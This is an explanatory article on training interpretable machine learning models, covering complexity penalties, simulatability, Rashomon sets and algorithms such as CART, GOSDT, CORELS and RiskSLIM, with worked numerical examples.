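# Training machine learning models to be interpretable: sparsity and simulatability as optimisation targets

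## What it means to train a model to be easy to follow

Interpretable machine learning studies models whose workings a person can follow. Many researchers train a model for accuracy alone and try to explain it afterwards. Others build readability into training by penalising complicated models. This requires a measure of complexity, which is nearly always computed from the model itself, for instance by counting its rules or weights, because testing human readers at every training step would be far too slow. Whether such counts track what people can do with a model is an empirical question, and it is less settled than their routine use suggests.

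Most of this work concerns supervised learning, in which a model is trained on examples with known answers. Each example might be a past loan applicant, described by features (income, debts and payment history) and a label (whether the applicant later defaulted). A training algorithm searches a family of models for the one with the lowest loss, a number that grows with the errors in a model's predictions. Designers then judge the model by its error on examples not used in training, because a flexible enough model can memorise the training examples.

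### The penalised objective

Nothing in the loss favours a model that a person could read. To change that, the designer adds a second term:

minimise over f:  (1/n) Σᵢ loss(f, zᵢ) + λ × Ω(f)

Here f is a candidate model and zᵢ is one of the n training examples. Ω is the regulariser, or penalty, which rises with the model's complexity, regardless of its errors. λ, the penalty strength, sets how much accuracy training will give up to lower the penalty. The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the typical set-up, with C in place of λ. It also allows hard constraints alongside the penalty, such as a limit on the model's size.

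Suppose the loss is the error rate, Ω counts the questions in a decision tree, and λ is 0.01. A tree with 3 questions and 10% error scores 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. A tree with 9 questions and 8% error scores 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17, so training selects the smaller tree. At this λ, an extra question must remove more than one percentage point of error to improve the score. If λ is 0.001, the scores become 0.103 and 0.089, and training selects the larger tree. The scale of λ depends on the details of the formula. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) penalises neural networks that only a decision tree with long paths could imitate. It adds up the loss over the examples instead of averaging it, and one of its experiments uses a λ of 2,000.

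The 2021 survey lists two ways to choose λ. One is cross-validation, which means holding out part of the data, measuring the error there, repeating with other parts, and keeping the λ that predicts best. The other is to ask the user how to trade error against readability. A penalty often improves predictions on new data because it stops the model from memorising the training data. Cross-validation will find the λ that does this best, but it doesn't measure readability. Someone who wants a readable model for its own sake may need a larger λ, and then has to decide how much extra error to accept.

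Statisticians can also read the formula in terms of probability. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (Lage, Ross and colleagues, 2018) describes the goal as finding the model M that maximises p(X | M) × p(M). The first factor is the probability of the data X if the model is right, and the second is a prior, the weight given to M before seeing the data. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which −log p(X | M) is the loss and −log p(M) is the penalty. If the prior is proportional to exp(−λΩ(M)), the penalty is λΩ(M) plus a constant. With Ω a count of nodes and λ = 0.7, each additional node roughly halves a model's prior weight. The best-known case is the L1 penalty, which grows with the absolute size of a model's coefficients and drives many of them to exactly zero. It corresponds to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. *A Survey on the Explainability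 of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) describes a more literal example, Bayesian Rule Set, whose prior depends on the total number of rules.

A prior for interpretability records what a reader needs from a model, so the word "prior" can mislead here. It ordinarily refers to what somebody believes about the world, but a person can prefer a model that predicts sepsis survival from three yes-or-no questions without believing that those questions govern who survives. The arithmetic is the same either way, so p(M) could in principle be anything measurable about a model, including how well people can work with it.

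### Trees, rule lists and rule sets

Three kinds of model are common in this literature. A decision tree puts each input through a sequence of yes-or-no questions, one at each node, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the prediction. A rule list is a series of if-then rules read in order, and the first rule that applies gives the prediction. A rule set, also called a decision set, has no order. In the version that Rudin and colleagues describe, the prediction is positive if at least one rule applies.

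Decision trees, rule lists and rule sets are closely related. Every rule list is a lopsided decision tree, and writing out each path of a tree as a rule turns it into a rule list. But readers have to follow them differently. Suppose a rule list begins "if the applicant missed a payment last year, refuse; otherwise, if income is above £30,000, approve". The second rule applies only to applicants who also missed no payment, although it mentions just their income. A tenth rule would depend on nine such unstated conditions. *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks* (2021) makes this criticism of rule lists. Each rule in a rule set can be read on its own, although a reader must still check them all to confirm a negative answer.

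A sparse model has few non-zero or active parts, such as coefficients in a linear model, leaves in a tree or rules in a list. In their survey, Rudin and colleagues argue for sparsity because people can handle only about seven items at once, give or take two, and, more practically, because a model with 5 hand-typed inputs leaves less room for typing errors than one with 130. They don't equate sparsity with interpretability, since an image classifier that used only a few pixels would be very sparse but not easy to understand.

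Average path length is the mean number of tests a decision tree applies to an input before it reaches an output, taken over some set of inputs. When a simple model stands in for a complicated one, fidelity is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output. Fidelity differs from accuracy in that a tree with 90% fidelity to a neural network misrepresents the network's output on one input in ten, whether or not that output was correct.

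### Simulatability

All of these counts are meant to capture something about a reader. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the clearest early statement of what that might be. Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without defining the word, and proposed several narrower notions, including simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction".

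Lipton noticed that simulatability covers both the size of the whole model and the work needed for one prediction. These can differ greatly in a decision tree. A full tree in which every path has ten questions contains 1,023 questions in total. A person can check a single loan decision by answering ten of them, but would have to keep all 1,023 in mind to hold the whole model in their head.

Lipton concedes that what counts as "reasonable" time is subjective, though the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. Even so, the standard implies that no family of models is inherently interpretable. A linear model with thousands of features, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still find it convenient to sort models by family. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi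 and colleagues, 2026), which compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 data sets, lists decision trees under simulatability and linear models under "decomposability", Lipton's term for models whose parts each make sense on their own. On Lipton's account, such labels hold only for models below a certain size.

### Two trees

A training penalty has to measure either a model's size or the effort needed to follow it, and these can differ. A smaller tree can take more effort to follow than a larger one with the same error rate.

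Tree A is a chain of 5 questions. At each question some inputs get their answer and leave, and the rest go on to the next. The shares that leave are 70%, 15%, 8%, 4% and 3%. The average path length is therefore

0.70×1 + 0.15×2 + 0.08×3 + 0.04×4 + 0.03×5 = 1.55.

Tree B has 3 questions, one at the top and one on each side below it, so every input meets exactly 2.

| | Tree A | Tree B |
|---|---|---|
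| Questions (nodes) | 5 | 3 |
| Leaves | 6 | 4 |
| Average path length | 1.55 | 2 |
| Longest path | 5 | 2 |

Training selects B if the penalty is on the number of nodes and A if it is on average path length. Because A and B have equal errors, this holds for every λ above zero.

Both choices are reasonable. A clinic that takes patients through the tree one at a time saves work with A. But with A, an auditor who has to approve the whole model must check five questions instead of three, and the 3% of patients at the bottom of the chain go through all five. Wu and colleagues chose average path length because a node count might rule out an accurate tree that, like A, is quick for most cases but needs more complex logic for a few outliers.

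Average path length, unlike node count, depends on the distribution of inputs. If A were applied to a population in which 20% of inputs left at each question, its average path would rise to 3, even though its questions were unchanged. B would then have both fewer nodes and a shorter average path.

The proxies also disagree on trained models. Lage and colleagues trained 500 decision trees on each of three data sets and 250 neural networks on a fourth, all above a set level of accuracy. They scored the models on four proxies: average path length, average number of distinct features on a path, number of nodes, and number of features used anywhere. For the networks, they scored small trees that imitate the network around a given input. The best model by one proxy sometimes ranked similarly under another and sometimes much lower. A designer's choice of proxy, even if made out of habit, can therefore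 change which model people get.

### Why the penalty may cost little accuracy

A penalty pulls training away from the lowest possible loss, but it may often reduce accuracy only slightly, because a data set rarely has one clearly best model, as the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) observed. Given 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear regression. Generally, many of the resulting models come within 1% of the lowest error but lead to quite different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting points and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He named this the Rashomon Effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

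Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the observation into a definition. Fix a family of models F and a tolerance θ. The Rashomon set contains every model in F whose training loss is within θ of the best:

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ }.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the family that falls inside this set. If the share is large, some of the good models are probably simple. To see why, consider an idealised family of 100,000 models, of which 1% are nearly as good as the best. If 526 models are drawn at random, the chance that none of them is good is about 0.99 to the power 526, or half a percent, so this much smaller family almost certainly includes a near-best model. If only 0.1% are good, the smaller family needs 5,156 members for the same odds.

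Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not a random sample of complicated ones, and they offer a more realistic argument that does not assume they are. If every model in the large family has a simple model close to it, and the loss changes smoothly from one model to its neighbours, then a large enough Rashomon set must contain simple models. But the relevant set depends on error over all future data, which nobody can measure. They suggest an indirect sign instead. If several quite different methods score about the same on a data set, searching for a simple model is probably worthwhile.

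*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares seven methods, including boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, on credit data from the American scoring company FICO. Their accuracies ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%, each with a margin of around two points. A single decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%. The organisers of the competition that released the data had assumed that no model could be both interpretable and accurate on it.

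Breiman drew the opposite lesson from his own work, that accuracy and simplicity conflict. On a letter-recognition task, a single tree had an error rate of 12.4%, while a random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, had one of 3.4%. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, answers that Breiman judged all decision trees by those his own CART algorithm could find. CART picks its questions one at a time and never searches for the best tree overall, which computers in 1984 could hardly have done. The other part of the answer is that some prediction tasks are noisier than others. Two loan applicants with identical records can end up with different labels because default is partly a matter of chance, but chance doesn't determine whether a photograph contains a chair.

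*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains how noise in the labels leads analysts to simpler models. The noise makes the loss vary more from sample to sample, so complicated models fit the training data better than they predict new cases. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler family, in which a larger fraction of the models is close to the best. Breiman's own results fit this explanation only in part. On diabetes data, where even the forest was wrong 24.2% of the time, the single tree was almost as good, at 25.3%. On data about types of glass, the forest was wrong nearly as often, at 22.0%, but the tree did much worse, at 30.4%.

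The argument fails when a complicated function determines the labels without noise, because few models then perform nearly as well as the best. Rudin accepts that this is why very complex networks dominate vision and language. Noise is not strictly necessary for the argument to hold, however. The labels in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, are clean, but almost every method does well because the classes lie far apart. The argument also fails when the aim is to imitate an existing model, since the target is then a fixed function rather than noisy data. Rudin and colleagues expect a trade-off in this case between the imitation's simplicity and its fidelity, for example when a small tree stands in for a neural network.

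Coverage can also fail. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the questions in a tree come from a suitably simple class, a fixed target falls into exactly one of three cases. Suppose the target is a disc in the plane. If the tree can only make horizontal cuts, there are data distributions on which it can't get arbitrarily close to the target, however deep it is. If it can cut along any straight line, it can get arbitrarily close on every distribution, but no single limit on depth works for all of them, because points concentrated near the disc's edge require more and more cuts. If there is also a ring of fixed width around the disc that contains no data, a polygon fits inside the ring, so a tree of fixed depth is enough for every such distribution and every level of accuracy. Ordinary trees are more restricted than those in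 the second case, because each question tests a single feature. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) attributes their weakness against neural networks on very large data sets with poorly defined features to this restriction.

The argument has limits even where it holds. According to the 2021 survey, accuracy and interpretability don't generally conflict, but sparsity almost always reduces accuracy once models get extremely small. Billa and colleagues also measured significantly longer training times for methods that optimise sparsity directly. Two models with the same average error can disagree about individual people, so replacing one with the other may change who gets a loan. Most of the evidence comes from Rudin and collaborators who also write the sparse-model software they recommend. The case is still good for noisy tables of meaningful features, but it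 is much weaker for machine learning in general.

### Proxy, simulatability and comprehension

A further limit, which matters more for what follows, is that "simple" in these theorems refers to a mathematical property of a family of models, such as how many members it has. Proving that a simple model exists therefore doesn't show that anyone can follow it.

A proxy is a quantity computed from the model alone or by running a set of inputs through it, such as the number of nodes, rules or non-zero weights, or the average path length. It is exact, takes little compute and requires no human participants. Billa and colleagues say they relied on proxies because many aspects of interpretability rest on subjective human judgement, which would not have allowed a consistent comparison at the scale of their study.

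Simulatability, by contrast, depends on the reader. To measure it, an experimenter gives people a model and an input, asks them to predict the model's output, and records their accuracy and response time. Lage and colleagues used the response time. They took the task from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who propose it for cases where the model's purpose is not yet settled. Tree A has a shorter average path than Tree B, but finding out whether people answer faster with A requires testing them.

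Comprehension goes beyond simulating a model to explaining it, spotting its mistakes, foreseeing its behaviour and judging when to rely on it. Lipton retells a case in which a model for pneumonia patients assigned a lower risk of death to those who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because doctors had treated these patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, it would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered their risk. A reader could correctly apply the rule "asthma lowers the risk" every time in a second or two, and a penalty on length would not discourage it. But recognising that the rule is dangerous takes some knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma.

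## Penalties on leaves, rules and coefficients

The oldest complexity penalties are for models that people read directly, and they count visible parts, such as the leaves of a tree, the rules in a list, or the non-zero coefficients in a formula. These counts are easy to state but hard to optimise. A leaf is either present or absent, so training can't reduce the count by small adjustments and has to search among separate models. Most of the progress since the 1980s has been in search methods. The counts have changed much less, and each leaves out things that matter to a reader.

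### Growing and pruning a tree

Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published CART (*Classification and Regression Trees*) in 1984, and it is still a standard way to train a decision tree. It first grows a large tree and then cuts it back. To grow the tree, the algorithm tries every feature and threshold as the top question, keeps the one that best separates the labels, and repeats this on each side of the split. It never goes back to change an earlier question, which is why computer scientists call it greedy.

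The usual measure of separation is Gini impurity. For two labels with shares p and 1 − p, it equals 1 − p² − (1 − p)², which is zero when every example has the same label. The error rate would be a poor guide at this stage because it can miss useful questions. Suppose 80% of loan applicants repaid, and a question divides them into two equal groups with repayment rates of 95% and 65%. The best prediction for both groups is still "will repay", so the error stays at 20%, but the average Gini impurity falls from 0.32 to 0.275.

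Left alone, this process continues until almost every leaf contains a single label, by which point the tree has memorised a good deal of noise. CART then prunes it using a penalty on leaves:

R(T) + λ × leaves(T)

R(T) is the share of training examples that tree T gets wrong. (Books on CART usually write α for λ.) The algorithm doesn't need to try values of λ one at a time. For each question t, it compares R(t), the share of the whole training set that t would get wrong as a leaf, with R(Tₜ), the share that the branch now hanging from t gets wrong.

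g(t) = (R(t) − R(Tₜ)) / (leaves(Tₜ) − 1)

For each question in the tree, g is the error that its branch removes per extra leaf. The question with the smallest g is the weakest link. The algorithm turns that question into a leaf, recalculates g for the questions above it, and repeats until only one leaf remains.

For example, a decision tree might have five leaves and 8% training error. Its top question leads to two others. The left one leads to two leaves, and the right one leads to one leaf and a further question with two leaves.

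| Question | Error as a leaf | Error of its branch | Leaves in its branch | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 40% | 8% | 5 | 0.08 |
| Left | 5% | 3% | 2 | 0.02 |
| Right | 14% | 5% | 3 | 0.045 |
| Lower right | 5.5% | 4.5% | 2 | 0.01 |

Pruning removes the lower-right question first, giving a tree with four leaves and 9% error. This raises g for the question above it from 0.045 to 0.08, because that branch now has only two leaves and 6% error. The left question goes next, at g = 0.02, giving three leaves and 11% error. The right question follows at 0.08 and the top one at 0.21. So the best pruned tree has five leaves if λ is below 0.01, four if it is between 0.01 and 0.02, three up to 0.08, two up to 0.21, and one above that. Varying λ therefore produces only five trees, each a pruned version of the one before.

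Cross-validation then picks among them, usually with the data split into ten parts. Breiman and his co-authors suggested favouring simplicity slightly by choosing the smallest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest.

Pruning can only remove questions, so those that remain are ones the greedy stage chose. Suppose applicants default when exactly one of two conditions holds. Neither condition alone helps separate the labels, so the greedy stage may well start with an irrelevant question and need many more to recover. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that on some data distributions greedy growth does barely better than guessing, while a search that looks a few questions ahead gets almost everything right.

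Greedy trees are also larger than they need to be on less contrived data. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) generated data from random trees at most three questions deep. Given enough examples, both CART and an exact method reached 100% accuracy, but CART needed 11 leaves and the exact method 8, the size of the true tree. How much this matters depends on the proxy. They cite a 1995 study by Murthy and Salzberg, which found that greedy trees had about twice the maximum depth of the true tree but an average path length very close to the best possible, so someone who only follows single predictions might hardly notice the difference.

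### Searching all trees for the best one

In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) used an algorithm called OSDT to apply the penalised objective to every possible tree, not just the pruned versions of one. The objective has the same form as CART's pruning formula: the share of training examples misclassified, plus λ times the number of leaves.

Suppose the candidates are a tree with 4 leaves and 12% error and a tree with 8 leaves and 9% error. At λ = 0.01, the small tree scores 0.12 + 0.04 = 0.16 and the large one 0.09 + 0.08 = 0.17, so the small tree minimises the objective. At λ = 0.005, the scores are 0.14 and 0.13, so the large tree does. The two trees tie at λ = 0.03 / 4 = 0.0075, where the penalty on the four extra leaves equals the three percentage points of error they remove.

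Comparing two trees is easy, but there are a great many trees. With ten yes-or-no features, Hu and colleagues count 1,000 trees up to two questions deep, about 5 million up to three deep, and about 9 × 10²⁰ up to four deep. OSDT avoids looking at most of them by a method called branch and bound. It builds trees up gradually, and in each partly built tree it treats some leaves as final and the others as open to further splitting. Errors in the final leaves will remain however the rest of the tree grows, and the number of leaves can only go up. Therefore

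errors in the final leaves + λ × current number of leaves

is a lower bound: no tree grown from this one can score less. If the bound is no better than the best complete tree found so far, the algorithm discards the partial tree along with everything that could grow from it.

In the example with λ = 0.01, suppose the best score so far is 0.16. A partial tree with six leaves, whose final leaves already misclassify 10% of the data, has a bound of 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16, so the algorithm discards it. A partial tree with five leaves and 10.5% error in its final leaves has a bound of 0.105 + 0.05 = 0.155, which is below the best score. But growing it would add at least one leaf, raising the bound to at least 0.165. The algorithm therefore checks this tree as it stands and skips all its descendants, possibly billions of them.

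Other bounds follow from λ alone. A leaf that predicts the majority label is wrong on at most half of its examples, so splitting a leaf that holds less than 2λ of the data can't reduce the error by as much as λ, the penalty for the extra leaf. At λ = 0.01, OSDT can ignore any tree with a question that fewer than 2% of the examples reach. The penalty therefore makes the search feasible as well as making the tree readable, and a very small λ can make the search impractically slow.

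Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) improved on OSDT with GOSDT, the algorithm introduced in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. Different series of questions can isolate the same group of examples. The best branch for that group is the same however it was reached, so GOSDT solves the problem once and reuses the answer. It also keeps upper and lower bounds on the best score for each group. If the two sides of one question have lower bounds that add up to 0.15, and the two sides of another have upper bounds that add up to 0.14, GOSDT can drop the first question without solving either side. If the user stops it early, it reports how far from optimal its current tree could be. For Monk 2, a classic test problem, Rudin and colleagues show a GOSDT tree with 9 leaves and a CART tree with 16.

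Numerical features slow all of this down, because each possible threshold becomes a separate yes-or-no feature. Some programs save time by considering thresholds only between neighbouring examples with different labels. Lin and colleagues constructed a data set on which this shortcut lowers the best achievable training accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%. *Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) speeds up GOSDT with guesses from a boosted-tree model, in which many small trees each correct the errors of those before. The resulting tree is no longer certain to be the best one for the original data.

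SPLIT, an algorithm by Babbar and colleagues, is based on the observation that greedy choices harm accuracy most near the top of a tree. Near the leaves, few questions remain and the greedy choice is usually close to the best. SPLIT therefore searches exhaustively down to a set depth, typically two questions out of five, assuming that CART-style greedy growth will finish each branch. It then replaces the greedy branches with optimal ones. On data about bicycle rentals in Washington, SPLIT took about 10 seconds, compared with about 1,000 for GOSDT, with negligible loss of accuracy. A greedier variant took about one second.

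Exact search is now practical for small trees, and *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) reports that recent methods typically need seconds on real data. Depth is still the main limit. With 250 features and 100,000 examples, van der Linden and colleagues needed seconds for trees three questions deep and minutes for trees four deep. With a million examples, trees four deep took more than two hours.

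Researchers have also set λ too high. van der Linden and colleagues point out that setting λ = 1/8 to allow trees of up to 8 leaves rules out many trees with far fewer. A perfect tree with 8 leaves then scores 0 + 8/8 = 1, worse than a single leaf that always predicts the majority label, which scores at most 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. They also describe an earlier comparison in which a large λ limited GOSDT's trees to an average of 3.4 leaves or fewer on every data set. The researchers who ran it then questioned whether such trees should be called optimal.

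### What a leaf count leaves out

In a tree of yes-or-no questions, the number of leaves is always one more than the number of questions, so penalising either ranks trees the same way. The rankings can differ when a question can have more than two answers. *Branches* (2024), another exact method, penalises questions instead of leaves. Neither penalty accounts for a tree's shape. Eight leaves can belong to a balanced tree three questions deep or to a chain seven questions long. Babbar and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people rated deep trees as more interpretable than shallow ones with the same number of leaves.

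The penalty does not depend on the content of the questions either. "Is the patient over 60?" adds the same penalty as a question about a laboratory value that only a specialist would recognise, and five questions about age add the same penalty as five questions about different things. Thresholds can also look odd, because GOSDT places them halfway between neighbouring values in the training data. If one applicant earned £31,200 and the next £31,635, the tree may test whether income exceeds £31,417.50. That figure has no special meaning, though a loan officer would reasonably wonder whether it did.

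A designer can round the thresholds or remove obscure features before training. They can also compute the whole Rashomon set of near-optimal trees and let somebody choose among them, as in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees*.

### Rule lists

OSDT took its basic method from CORELS, an earlier algorithm for rule lists that Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) describe in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. CORELS minimises the share of training examples misclassified plus λ times the number of rules, not counting the final "otherwise".

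On records from Broward County, Florida, CORELS found this list for predicting whether a defendant would be arrested again within two years:

- If age is 18–20 and sex is male, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if age is 21–23 and there are 2–3 prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, if there are more than 3 prior offences, predict yes.
- Otherwise, predict no.

Its accuracy was about the same as that of COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool that American courts use.

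CORELS chooses and orders rules from a prepared stock of conditions. The first rule that applies to a person decides the prediction, so rules added at the end can't correct errors made by earlier ones. The error of the rules so far, plus λ times the number of rules, is therefore a lower bound on the penalised error of every longer list that begins with them. CORELS also uses the fact that reordering the opening rules doesn't change which people they capture as a group, so it keeps only the most accurate order. There are also far fewer lists than trees to search. With 20 features and at most two conditions per rule, there are about 2 billion lists of up to four rules, compared with 9 × 10²⁸ trees up to four questions deep. On the data sets they tried, Angelino and colleagues generally found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes.

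The penalty counts rules but not the conditions inside them, so "age is 21–23 and there are 2–3 prior offences" adds the same penalty as "more than 3 prior offences". A cap on the number of conditions limits this, but extra conditions up to the cap do not increase the penalty.

The penalty also doesn't depend on whether the order of the rules matters. All three rules in the Florida list predict yes, so a reader could shuffle them without changing any prediction, and could apply each rule without checking the others. If the predictions ran yes, no, yes, the penalty would be the same, but a reader would have to check the first two rules before applying the third.

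*Bayesian rule lists*, which Letham, Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2015, use priors to penalise both the number of rules in a list and the number of conditions in each rule. The designer sets an expected value for each, and the prior weight falls on either side of it according to a Poisson distribution. If the expected length is three, lists of m rules together receive weight in proportion to 3ᵐ/m!, so lists of three rules get about four times as much weight as lists of six, and one and a half times as much as lists of one. The penalty for an extra rule rises as the list grows, whereas in CORELS it is constant. Each list receives a small share of its group's weight, because the prior divides the weight equally among all candidate rules with the same number of conditions.

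The method then samples many lists, favouring those that score high when their prior is multiplied by their fit to the data. Angelino and her co-authors object that sampling cannot show how far the resulting list is from the best one.

Letham and colleagues used the method to predict strokes in patients with an irregular heartbeat. The first rule gives patients over 60 with hemiplegia (paralysis of one side of the body) a risk of 58.9%. A later rule gives patients aged 70 or under a risk of 4.6%. Reading that rule alone could badly understate a 65-year-old's risk, because an earlier rule gives anyone who has had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood to the brain, a risk of 23.8%. The priors account for length and width, but not for the medical vocabulary or the need to read the rules in order.

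### Decision sets

Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016) wanted rules that a person could read one at a time, and their *Interpretable Decision Sets* has perhaps the most detailed penalty in this literature. (They also compared decision sets with Bayesian rule lists in a user study.) It combines seven quantities:

| Quantity | Preferred direction |
|---|---|
| Number of rules | Fewer |
| Number of conditions, added up over all rules | Fewer |
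| Examples that fall under two rules with the same prediction | Fewer |
| Examples that fall under two rules with different predictions | Fewer |
| Labels that at least one rule predicts | More |
| Examples that fall under a rule with the wrong prediction | Fewer |
| Examples that at least one rule predicts correctly | More |

The method turns each quantity into a reward, multiplies it by a weight, and looks for the set of rules with the highest total. Exact search would be too slow, but the total is submodular, meaning that a given rule adds less to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. For such problems, a known local search procedure is guaranteed to find a set with at least two fifths of the best possible total.

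The overlap terms deal with conflicts between rules, which a rule list resolves by order. Suppose the rule "if the applicant missed a payment, refuse" covers 200 of 1,000 applicants, "if income is above £30,000, approve" covers 500, and 60 applicants fall under both. A rule list with the refusal first refuses those 60, but the approval rule doesn't mention the exception. In a decision set, they count as overlap. Training can remove the overlap by changing the second rule's condition to "income is above £30,000 and no missed payment", which makes the rule longer but states the exception explicitly.

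This is probably closer to what readers need, but it requires setting seven weights, and there is no obvious way to decide how many conditions should count as much as one overlapping applicant. The method also measures overlap only in training examples, so two contradictory rules incur no extra penalty if nobody in the training data satisfies both. If a future applicant does, the decision depends on a tie-breaking rule that isn't written in any of the rules themselves. As with trees and lists, there is no penalty for unfamiliar features or strange thresholds.

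### Linear models and point scores

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, trains such a model with the L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. This sum is far easier to optimise than a count of the nonzero coefficients, because it changes smoothly except where a coefficient is zero, but it penalises large coefficients more than small ones, whereas a count penalises them equally.

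When features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, and the loss is half the squared error, the lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by λ and stops at zero. If the unpenalised coefficients are 3, 0.8 and 0.3, and λ is 0.5, the lasso returns 2.5, 0.3 and 0. A penalty on the number of non-zero coefficients, set to the same cut-off, would return 3, 0.8 and 0. Both drop the weak feature, but the lasso also shrinks the other two coefficients. A reader who takes the lasso coefficients as measures of importance would think the first feature about eight times as influential as the second, when the unpenalised ratio is less than four. Analysts normally rescale features first because the penalty also depends on units. Recording income in thousands of pounds instead of pounds, for example, makes its coefficient and the penalty on it a thousand times larger.

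The lasso's coefficients are also awkward to use by hand. Doctors often prefer scores made of whole points, which rounding the coefficients can produce. But if three features each have a coefficient of 0.4, rounding sets all three to zero, even though together they contribute 1.2.

Ustun and Rudin (2016) avoided the problem by training directly with whole-number coefficients. Their method, SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model), minimises the error rate plus λ times the number of non-zero coefficients, and restricts the coefficients to small integers, for example from −10 to 10. SLIM therefore includes a feature only if it removes enough errors to offset the penalty, as OSDT does with leaves. A tiny additional penalty on the size of the coefficients makes the solver prefer 1 and 2 to 5 and 10 when both pairs give the same classifications.

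Its successor, RiskSLIM, produces probabilities. It replaces the error rate with the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes more than uncertain ones, and usually adds a hard limit on the number of features. Struck, Ustun and colleagues (2017) used RiskSLIM to build 2HELPS2B, a seizure risk score for hospital patients undergoing brain monitoring. It has six items, one worth two points and the others one each. The risk is 1 / (1 + e^(3 − points)), which gives 12% for one point, 27% for two, 50% for three and 73% for four. A doctor can add up the points without a calculator and read the risk from a small table.

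The count treats the six items alike, although a relative could report whether the patient has had a seizure before, while it takes training to recognise the two-point item, brief rhythmic discharges, on a recording. A count also doesn't measure how features relate to each other. When two features move together, the coefficient of one may have a surprising sign because it corrects for the other, and a reader who considers it alone will misinterpret it. Billa and colleagues also note that counting a polynomial model's terms understates the effort needed to interpret its squares and products.

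### How much accuracy sparse models give up

How much accuracy a small model loses depends on whether it is compared with a larger model of the same kind or with the best model of any kind. The largest study of single trees, by van der Linden and colleagues, used 109 data sets. When both methods were limited to the same depth, exact trees were more accurate on new data than CART's trees, by 1.3 percentage points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. With no limit on depth, CART's trees were very slightly more accurate than exact trees of depth five, but five times as large.

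That suggests sparsity barely reduces a single tree's accuracy, but the data sets favoured sparse trees. To keep the search manageable, the study excluded any with more than 50 features, more than 8 numerical features or more than 100,000 examples. In its additional tests, the loss of accuracy grew with the size of the data. With 10,000 examples of electricity prices, an exact tree with 8 leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with over a hundred. With more data, CART kept improving, and its trees reached tens of thousands of nodes on the largest sets, while a tree limited to 8 leaves was too small to use the extra information.

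Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti (2026), in *Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders*, compare their method, TREVIS, with boosted trees on 18 data sets. TREVIS trains a neural network to represent trees as points in a continuous space, then moves through that space towards trees that balance accuracy well against the number of leaves. The scores below are averages of F1, a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1.

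| Method | Mean F1 | Mean leaves |
|---|---|---|
| CART | 0.832 | 11.6 |
| GOSDT, with guessed bounds | 0.841 | 11.1 |
| TREVIS | 0.841 | 8.9 |
| DL8.5 (exact search, no leaf penalty) | 0.851 | 19.4 |
| DL8.5, with guessed bounds | 0.834 | 17.4 |
| Boosted trees | 0.855 | – |

On average, GOSDT scores about 0.014 below boosted trees and 0.01 below DL8.5. The gap with DL8.5 may come from GOSDT's shortcut of guessing bounds rather than from its leaf penalty, because DL8.5 did worse than GOSDT when both used it. GOSDT falls further behind on some datasets. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, it ran out of time and returned a tree with 5 leaves that scored 0.794, against 0.848 for boosted trees.

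The boosted trees are probably not the strongest available baseline, either. Fidone and colleagues used them as the reference for simplifying the features, but on the electricity data a single DL8.5 tree scored 0.811 and the boosted trees scored 0.784. A well-tuned ensemble of many deep trees would not normally score below one tree five questions deep, so the true gap to the best black-box model on data like these is probably wider than 0.014.

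Restricting a model to a linear form can reduce accuracy much more than penalising its coefficients does. Across 137 data sets with numerical targets, Billa and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the lasso and ordinary linear regression, although the lasso used fewer features. But both kinds of linear model were in the lowest group for accuracy. The leading methods were explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned curve for each feature, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula.

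On 79 classification data sets, the same study found no stable ranking among most methods. GOSDT's trees were much smaller than greedy trees and scored only slightly lower, but took roughly a hundred times as long to train. The study included only interpretable methods, so it doesn't show how their performance compares with that of black-box models.

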